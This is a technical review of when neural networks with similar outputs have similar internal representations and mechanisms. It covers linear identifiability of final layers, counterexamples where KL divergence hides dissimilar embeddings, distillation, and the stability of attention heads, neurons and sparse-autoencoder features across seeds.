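Similarity scores measure how alike two representations are, but not whether the networks' outputs forced them to be alike. For the last hidden layer, a theorem shows that if two networks have exactly the same outputs, then under a fairly mild condition their representations are linearly equivalent (related by an invertible linear map). But separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less.

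### How equal outputs determine the final layer

Most language models and classifiers compute their outputs in the same way. The network turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, called its embedding. It also has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length for every label or token $y$. The inner product of the two vectors is the logit of $y$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

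$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved the theorem for models of this form, which include GPT-2 and BERT. The two models must have the same set of labels and the same $M$, but their earlier layers can have entirely different designs.

The proof takes only a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two labels cancels the sum in the denominator, so

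$$\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model, with embedding $f'$ and label vectors $g'$, has the same outputs, its right-hand side has the same value. Now take $M$ labels $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and make the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$. Do the same for the second model to get $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$ for every input, and if $L$ is invertible,

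$$f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x).$$

The matrix in front of $f'(x)$ does not depend on $x$, so a single linear map relates the embeddings of all inputs.

The theorem assumes a diversity condition, which requires the differences between label vectors to span all $M$ dimensions and the embeddings to do the same. For next-token predictors, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes this as a final linear layer that is in some sense "full rank". The condition requires at least $M+1$ labels, and the smallest GPT-2 has far more than that, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions.

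In ordinary image classifiers, matching outputs often don't determine the last hidden layer. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 units in that layer, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which give at most nine independent differences between class scores. The output depends on the embedding only in those nine directions, so the embedding can take any value in the other 503 without changing the output. The spare hidden units in the XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues are a similar case.

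Even when the condition holds, linearly equivalent representations can differ greatly in shape. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the first coordinate of every label vector leaves all logits unchanged but stretches the representation in one direction. Canonical correlation, unlike CKA, ignores this stretching, so it is the natural measure for testing the theorem.

Roeder and colleagues used a variant of it to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layer was more similar across the models than any of three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but supports it only indirectly, because the four models have different outputs and embeddings of different lengths.

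### Nearly equal outputs with dissimilar embeddings

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that the theorem has no approximate version for KL divergence. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from linearly equivalent.

A classifier with four classes and two-dimensional embeddings is enough to show how this works. Suppose all label vectors have length $\rho$, and every image has an embedding of length 1 that points in the same direction as the vector for its class. The two models use these directions:

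| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | right | right |
| dog | up | left |
| truck | left | up |
| ship | down | down |

Model 2 is Model 1 with dogs and trucks swapped, and the embeddings have moved together with the label vectors. For a photograph of a cat, both models have a logit of $\rho$ for "cat" and 0 for "ship". Model 1 has 0 for "dog" and $-\rho$ for "truck", while Model 2 has these two the other way round. Both give "cat" exactly the same probability, and they differ only in how they divide part of the remainder. The same is true of the other three classes, with different pairs of wrong labels. The KL divergence between the models is

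$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}},$$

which is close to $\rho e^{-\rho}$ when $\rho$ is large. The two models' log probabilities for "dog" move further apart as $\rho$ grows, but the probabilities themselves shrink exponentially, so the divergence goes to zero. At $\rho=3$ the correct class gets 91% and the divergence is 0.13 nats. At $\rho=12$ the correct class gets over 99.99% and the divergence is 0.00007 nats.

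No linear map relates the two sets of embeddings, whatever $\rho$ is. Cats and trucks have opposite embeddings in Model 1, and a linear map turns opposite vectors into opposite vectors, but in Model 2 the embeddings of cats and trucks are at a right angle. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 at every $\rho$, because one direction (cats and ships against dogs and trucks) matches perfectly and the other not at all.

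By rearranging the labels more thoroughly, Nielsen and colleagues removed nearly all the similarity:

| Length of the label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If each input has only one correct label, the loss of both models provably goes to zero as the label vectors grow. When two models have low excess loss, their outputs must agree, but their final layers don't have to be similar, even if the excess is almost zero.

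### The role of unlikely labels

KL divergence weights each label by its probability, but the theorem's proof uses log ratios, which give rare labels as much weight as common ones. Suppose two classifiers both assign a probability close to 1 to "cat" for a photograph, but one assigns "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and the other one in a trillion. The logits for "spaceship", relative to "cat", differ by almost 14. This is a large difference for the embedding, but it adds only 0.000014 nats to the divergence.

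Language models are often in this position, because many contexts allow only a few plausible next tokens. If there are three, their probabilities determine two log ratios, which, for given label vectors, fix the embedding in two directions out of at least 768 in GPT-2. The remaining directions affect only tokens that hardly ever occur in that context, so the loss barely constrains them. Other contexts have other plausible tokens, which should make a language model's label vectors harder to rearrange than those of a classifier with one right answer per image. The theorem of Nielsen and colleagues does not quantify this difference.

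Something similar to the growth of the vectors in the construction also happens in training. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Thrampoulidis on linear next-token predictors with fixed embeddings. In these predictors, gradient descent fits the relative odds of the tokens that can follow a context, while the weights keep growing in a direction that separates those tokens from all the others. Weight decay or stopping training early would limit this growth.

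### Image classifiers with rearranged classes

Nielsen and colleagues looked for such rearrangements by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten seeds. They reduced the final embedding to two dimensions, which satisfies the diversity condition and makes the layout of the classes visible.

Images of the same class formed clusters. In every network, cats were next to dogs and automobiles were next to trucks. Airplanes and birds were neighbors in five of the ten networks, but in four others frogs were between them. The likely reason for this pattern is that separating similar-looking classes would reduce accuracy, while several positions work equally well for the other classes.

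In one pair of networks, trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first network and between automobiles and horses in the second. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two output distributions was about 1.13, more than in any row of the table above and nearly as much as the networks' own loss, so Nielsen and colleagues' description of the distributions as close is hard to accept. The pair is good evidence that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently, but the evidence that this can happen when outputs are nearly equal still comes from constructed models.

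### Distances that do bound dissimilarity

A distance between outputs can guarantee similar embeddings if it gives unlikely labels enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues define one from the log probabilities. For a label $y$ and a reference label $y_0$, let $s(y)$ be the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$. The main part of the distance is

$$\max_y\;\mathrm{std}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{s(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{s'(y)}\right],$$

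where $p'$ and $s'$ belong to the second model. Further terms treat the reference label in the same way, exchange the roles of inputs and labels, and compare the scales $s$ and $s'$. Longer label vectors increase the log probabilities and $s$ together, so they can't hide a rearrangement. For the constructed models in the table, this distance stayed at 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

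If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then the dissimilarity between the networks' embeddings, and between their label vectors, is at most $2M\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak for realistic sizes, because the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply, even with two-dimensional embeddings.

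Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance, the mean squared difference between the two models' logits after centering them to sum to zero. Calling it $d^2$, they prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the $M$-th largest variance of the first model's logits along their principal directions. In the four-class example, $d^2=2\rho^2$ and $\mu=\rho^2$, so the lower bound is 0 at every $\rho$. The true value is 0.5, so this bound can be loose too, but lengthening the label vectors at least doesn't make it misleading.

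KL divergence can limit the logit distance if no label ever has a probability below some $\tau$. The limit is

$$d^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000. At that value, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats would still allow a squared logit distance of over 2,000. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the limit even weaker.

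### Copying a network's probabilities or its logits

The choice of distance affects distillation in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained some student networks to match a teacher's probabilities by minimizing KL divergence, and others to match its logits by minimizing the squared difference. For each data set, they used five teachers and trained five students of each kind per teacher. One data set consists of synthetic bird images in 33 classes.

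| Data | Student matches | Accuracy on labels | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points | logits | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | logits | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| Bird images | probabilities | 93% | 0.42 |
| Bird images | logits | 92% | 0.99 |

Both kinds of students classified about equally well, but only those trained to match logits had final layers much like the teacher's. The bird images also had labels for attributes such as crest color. A linear classifier identified the right attribute 92% of the time from the teacher's embeddings, 72% from those of students trained to match logits, and 6% from those of students trained to match probabilities, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

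On the synthetic points and the bird images, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. Part of the gap must therefore come from how well each kind of training worked, rather than from the weakness of KL divergence as a guarantee. However, matching logits can make a student learn noise, since a teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise.

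Closeness in KL divergence may still make another kind of similarity more likely. Nielsen and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues, who found more agreement between models with nearest-neighbor scores than with linear measures. The four-class construction is compatible with this because it moves each class as a block. If the images in a class had slightly different embeddings, their nearest neighbors could stay the same while the arrangement of the classes changed.

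### Whether wider networks have more similar final layers

The size of the layers before the embedding doesn't appear in the theorems, so any effect of size has to come from training. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) tested for such an effect on points in a plane. They divided the plane into slices around the center and gave each pair of opposite slices its own label, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels in all. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units and a two-dimensional embedding, using 20 seeds for each combination.

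As the networks widened, the distance between their log probabilities and the dissimilarity of their representations both fell on average and varied less from pair to pair. Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with over 90% accuracy. With six labels, this removed four of the 20 narrowest networks and none of the widest. The filter probably made the narrow networks look more alike, so it is unlikely to have created the trend.

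Roeder and colleagues found the same trend in a more realistic setting. They trained networks to identify which patch from the lower half of a CIFAR-10 image belonged with a given patch from the upper half. They widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units while keeping the embedding at 64 dimensions and the amount of data constant. Linear similarity between pairs of networks rose as the layers widened, and it also rose when they increased the amount of data instead.

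Together these experiments are fair evidence that width makes final layers more similar when the embedding dimension is fixed. Neither experiment tests an embedding dimension that grows with the model, as it usually does in language models. This growth adds directions that the outputs have to determine and makes the $2M\varepsilon$ bound looser.

The results also cover only the last hidden layer. Extending them to earlier layers would require a version of the original theorem for intermediate representations, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem. The existing proof uses only the value of $f(x)$, so two networks could have linearly equivalent final embeddings but compute them in quite different ways.

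## Whether the same function is computed in the same way

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior by the internal steps that produce it, and they usually study a single trained network. How far their explanations apply to networks trained from other random seeds, or to larger models, depends on how similarly networks compute the same function.

### What the function fixes in a linear network

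*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every exact solution for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$, and its hidden representation is $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged but changes the representation to $Qh$.

Suppose the task is to copy two numbers. One solution sets both $W_1$ and $W_2$ to the identity matrix. Another is

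$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both networks copy their inputs perfectly. In the first, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have perpendicular representations, with a cosine similarity of 0. In the second, their representations are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, with a similarity of 0.995. Anyone who looked only at the hidden layer would think the second network treats the two inputs as almost the same.

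The hidden layer only has to keep the information that the function's output depends on. Braun and colleagues show how weak this requirement is. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they chose an exact solution whose hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant.

Further conditions can remove the freedom. Among all solutions to the copying task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights use a rotation or reflection for $W_1$ and its inverse for $W_2$, so the two inputs always have perpendicular representations. In general, the training data fully determine how similar the inputs' representations are in such a solution. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs does not determine these similarities, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$.

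The two solutions in the copying example differ in how well they resist noise in their weights. Small independent noise on every weight causes an expected squared error proportional to the sum of squared weights. That sum is 4 for the first solution and 203 for the second, so the same noise causes about 50 times as much expected squared error in the second.

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function in different ways, as in the XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still predicted the same label for every image in the training set. Its weights also came from a deliberate search rather than ordinary training.

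### Several valid explanations of one network

A mechanistic explanation usually consists of a circuit, which is the part of the network responsible for some behavior, and an account of what the circuit computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, such as an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each.

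Even XOR has more than one natural algorithm. One can compute "A or B" and "A and B" and require the first without the second, or compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues looked for such algorithms in two ways. First, they searched for subnetworks that compute XOR on their own, then assigned logic gates to the units. Second, they started from an algorithm and searched for units that correspond to its intermediate values. To check a match, they copied those units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and tested whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm.

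Neither approach gave a unique answer. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and several assignments of gates fitted the same subnetwork. Both recipes tested passed the copying test perfectly, each in more than one place.

A researcher could therefore explain two identical copies of a network in two different ways, so different explanations do not prove that two networks compute differently. Methods for finding circuits can also return different circuits when run twice on the same data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a more stable procedure for image classifiers. On average, two runs shared 97% of the components that either selected. This stability makes comparisons between networks more reliable, but other circuits could still be valid.

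### Traces of earlier training

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether differences between networks disappear once the networks train on the same data. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

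Within 10,000 steps of this common training, the two networks in 16 of 20 pairs were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, and both were at 97% or higher. At that point, the networks in a pair still assigned different labels to 3.1% of images, and the CKA between them averaged 0.86 over two hidden layers. Five pairs trained for 50,000 steps ended with a CKA of 0.81, and their labels differed on 2.9% of images.

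This disagreement is small only because the networks make few errors. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, so the disagreement could be at most 2.9%. It was 2.7%, which means the two networks had hardly any mistakes in common.

Their hidden layers nevertheless contained much the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of each network, and with 500 labeled images per digit, the classifiers' accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. Part of the lasting difference may come from ReLU units that have stopped responding and learning. In a comparison of only five pairs, using a variant of ReLU that lets through a small fraction of each negative value raised CKA after 50,000 steps from 0.845 to 0.885 and lowered disagreement from 2.6% to 1.4%.

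The experiment shows that common training did not make the networks converge, but it does not show that they retain the order of the tasks specifically. Summers and Dinneen found that a tiny change to one weight causes nearly as much disagreement as a new seed, so any early difference might have had the same effect. Testing whether the order itself matters would require comparing these pairs with pairs that learned the digits in the same order from different seeds.

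### Straight paths between trained networks

Another way to compare two networks is to average their weights and test the result. This can fail completely when the networks compute the same function but have their units in a different order. Take the network $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and a copy with its two units swapped. After averaging, each unit has an incoming weight of 0, a constant of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2.5, so the network outputs 2.5 for every input. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging makes the two sets of weights identical, so the averaged network computes the original function.

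*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Entezari and colleagues (2021) with bringing this reordering into the study of paths between separately trained networks. Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) found reorderings after which the loss stayed low along the whole line between two networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) notes that this also required wide networks. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the layers had to be 32 times their normal width.

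Reordering neurons does not seem to be enough to align transformers, because other changes to their weights, such as rotations, also preserve the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allowed a broader set of such changes and connected vision transformers trained from different seeds by a straight line between their weights, with no rise in loss on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The same method can align two transformers of different widths.

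Ito and colleagues found that widening networks makes low-loss straight paths between them much more likely, even without any reordering of neurons. In the averaged network, each layer's output is approximately a weighted sum of the outputs of the corresponding layers in the two original networks. These results suggest that wide networks may learn different mechanisms, rather than the same mechanism stored in a different order.

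A calculation with two-layer linear networks shows why this matters. If the networks compute $A_2A_1x$ and $B_2B_1x$, the network with averaged weights computes

$$\tfrac14\left(A_2A_1+B_2B_1+A_2B_1+B_2A_1\right)x.$$

If $A_2$ does not read from the directions that $B_1$ writes to, and $B_2$ does not read from those that $A_1$ writes to, the last two terms are zero and the output is half the average of the two functions. Halving all the scores does not change which label has the highest score, so this network assigns the same labels as the average of the two originals. It carries out both computations side by side, however different they are. Wide layers have more room for two computations to run without interfering with each other.

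Networks joined by a low-loss path could therefore use different mechanisms, though some evidence suggests that they at least respond to the same properties of the input. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a forum post that summarizes earlier experiments, reports that fine-tuned copies of BERT joined by such a path handled unfamiliar inputs in similar ways. Connected vision models were unaffected by the same changes to the data. However, two classifiers could both rely on an object's shape instead of its background and still detect the shape by different steps.

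### Attention heads in retrained language models

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can take information from. Two models given the same text assign these weights over the same set of tokens, so researchers can compare their heads without first aligning hidden units.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across separately trained copies of 26 small architectures with up to 124 million parameters. They trained most architectures from 50 random seeds and the largest from five. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention weights. In one eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.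 Middle layers were generally the least similar across copies, especially in deeper models. The deepest models were also trained on a different and larger corpus, so depth may not be the only cause of this difference.

Weight decay made the heads of deeper models considerably more alike while hardly changing the loss. This fits the linear theory, in which a preference for small weights rules out many of the different weights that could compute the same function. It also shows that training settings can affect whether an explanation of one model carries over to another, even when they hardly affect performance.

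The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, was more similar across seeds than the attention heads were. Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The difference is still plausible because different sets of heads could together add similar information to the stream.

Some kinds of attention head appear in every copy. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token, which work with induction heads, in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The training step alone explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best previous-token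 head attended to the previous token. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and peaked at a higher level of attention to that token.

The heads' positions in the network varied much more. A Pythia model trained from a new seed is therefore likely to develop a previous-token head, but that head is unlikely to be in the same position. Attention weights show only where a head draws information from, not what the model does with it.

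In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how attention heads affect the output on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a sentence with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. In each of five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in random seed, exactly one pair of heads was enough to switch the answer more than 90% of the time.

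At a required success rate above 95%, some copies needed three heads and others still needed two. This is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because a copy whose best pair succeeds 95.1% of the time needs two heads, while one whose best pair succeeds 94.9% needs at least three. In one copy, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

The number of heads also showed no steady trend with size. In one family of newer models, recalling the capital of a country took three heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

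### Matching neurons and features

Individual neurons seldom have a close counterpart in another copy of the same model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five copies trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted the correlation they got after randomly rotating the other copy's layers. The average difference exceeded 0.5 for 4.16% of neurons in GPT2-small and 1.23% in GPT2-medium. Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT2-small, had 1.26%, so these results are not clear evidence that the share declines with size.

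The neurons with counterparts usually had a clear role, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma. The rest may still represent shared features, but each network may spread those features over several neurons differently. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and a small Pythia model.

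Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features that are spread over many neurons. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature. But sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so two of them trained on the same language model can find different features.

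Three papers measured this effect: *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026). All three counted two features as a match only if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but their other requirements differed.

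| Source | Language model | Further requirement for a match | Features matched after retraining the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | none | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia, 160 million parameters | one-to-one, by two sets of weights | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | one-to-one, by two sets of weights | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | several, including pruned versions | each is the other's nearest match | 1.1% to 3.9% |

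The language models stayed fixed, so none of this variation comes from them. The lower figure for Llama doesn't show that larger models have less stable features, because Llama's dictionary was also four times as large. When Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary for a single Pythia model, the share of matches fell.

The most common features seem to be more stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappeared contributed little to predictions. As a group, these features covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders mostly learned different directions within a shared region.

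In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) separated variation due to the autoencoders from variation between the models. They matched each feature in a Pythia model with the feature in another autoencoder whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| only the autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| the language model's seed as well | 0.76 |
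| the architecture as well (Mamba instead of a transformer) | 0.74 |

Retraining only the autoencoder lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Changing the language model's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by another 0.02. These effects may not add up exactly, but they suggest that the autoencoder causes most of the apparent difference between seeds. The models had only 130 million to 160 million parameters, so the result doesn't show how size affects the correlation.

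Comparing two features by direction and by when they are active can give opposite answers about whether they are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. Anyone who claims that two networks share a feature therefore has to state which measure they used.

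A more consistent tool is not necessarily more accurate, because a tool that returned the same list of features for every network would be perfectly consistent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly considers agreement between runs desirable but less important than whether the features describe the mechanisms the network uses.

### When an explanation can be expected to carry over

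Whether an explanation of one copy of a model holds in another depends partly on what the explanation is about. Trott lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: they may do the same thing, emerge at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar weights. Induction heads correspond fairly well in the first four ways. They are simple and help predict almost any text, so training favors them in every copy. Wang and colleagues even found a similar circuit in Mamba, although it stores information about a token one position later.

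Explanations of exact locations in the network, or of abilities that only some seeds acquire, are much less likely to carry over from one copy to another. Differences in the copies' outputs also limit how well an explanation can carry over. If two copies give different labels to 3% of inputs, an explanation that correctly predicts every label of one copy must be wrong about the other on that 3%.

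Matching outputs cannot establish that an explanation of one network also holds for another. He and colleagues constructed two networks of noisy units, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a fixed delay, so no number of tests of these outputs can tell the networks apart. Also recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

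Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an explanation without writing the explanation down. They alter parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether the altered model's representations are closer to those of its original than to those of the other model. The score is near 0 if they are always closer to the original's, and near 1 if this is true only half the time.

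To check the method, Sun and Toneva built transformers that test whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list first, and two found duplicates by counting. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms.

They then applied the method to language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Pairs of models had an average score of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies and suggests that an explanation of a small Pythia model can hold for one many times larger. However, some pairs from different families scored higher than expected. The method also requires knowing each model's circuit in advance,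 and it relies on how similar the models' representations are, which can vary even when the function does not.

A more direct test is to state the explanation as a prediction about interventions and check it on the other copy. One such prediction was that intervening on some pair of heads would switch the answer more than 90% of the time. This held for all five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in seed, but not for OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture but was trained separately on other data. Switching the answer that often in the original model required intervening on three heads.

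Such a test needs many prompts when the success rate is close to the threshold. He and colleagues examined claims in which the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. A researcher who relied only on the measured success rates would wrongly accept such a claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Two copies with the same true success rates could therefore appear to need different explanations.
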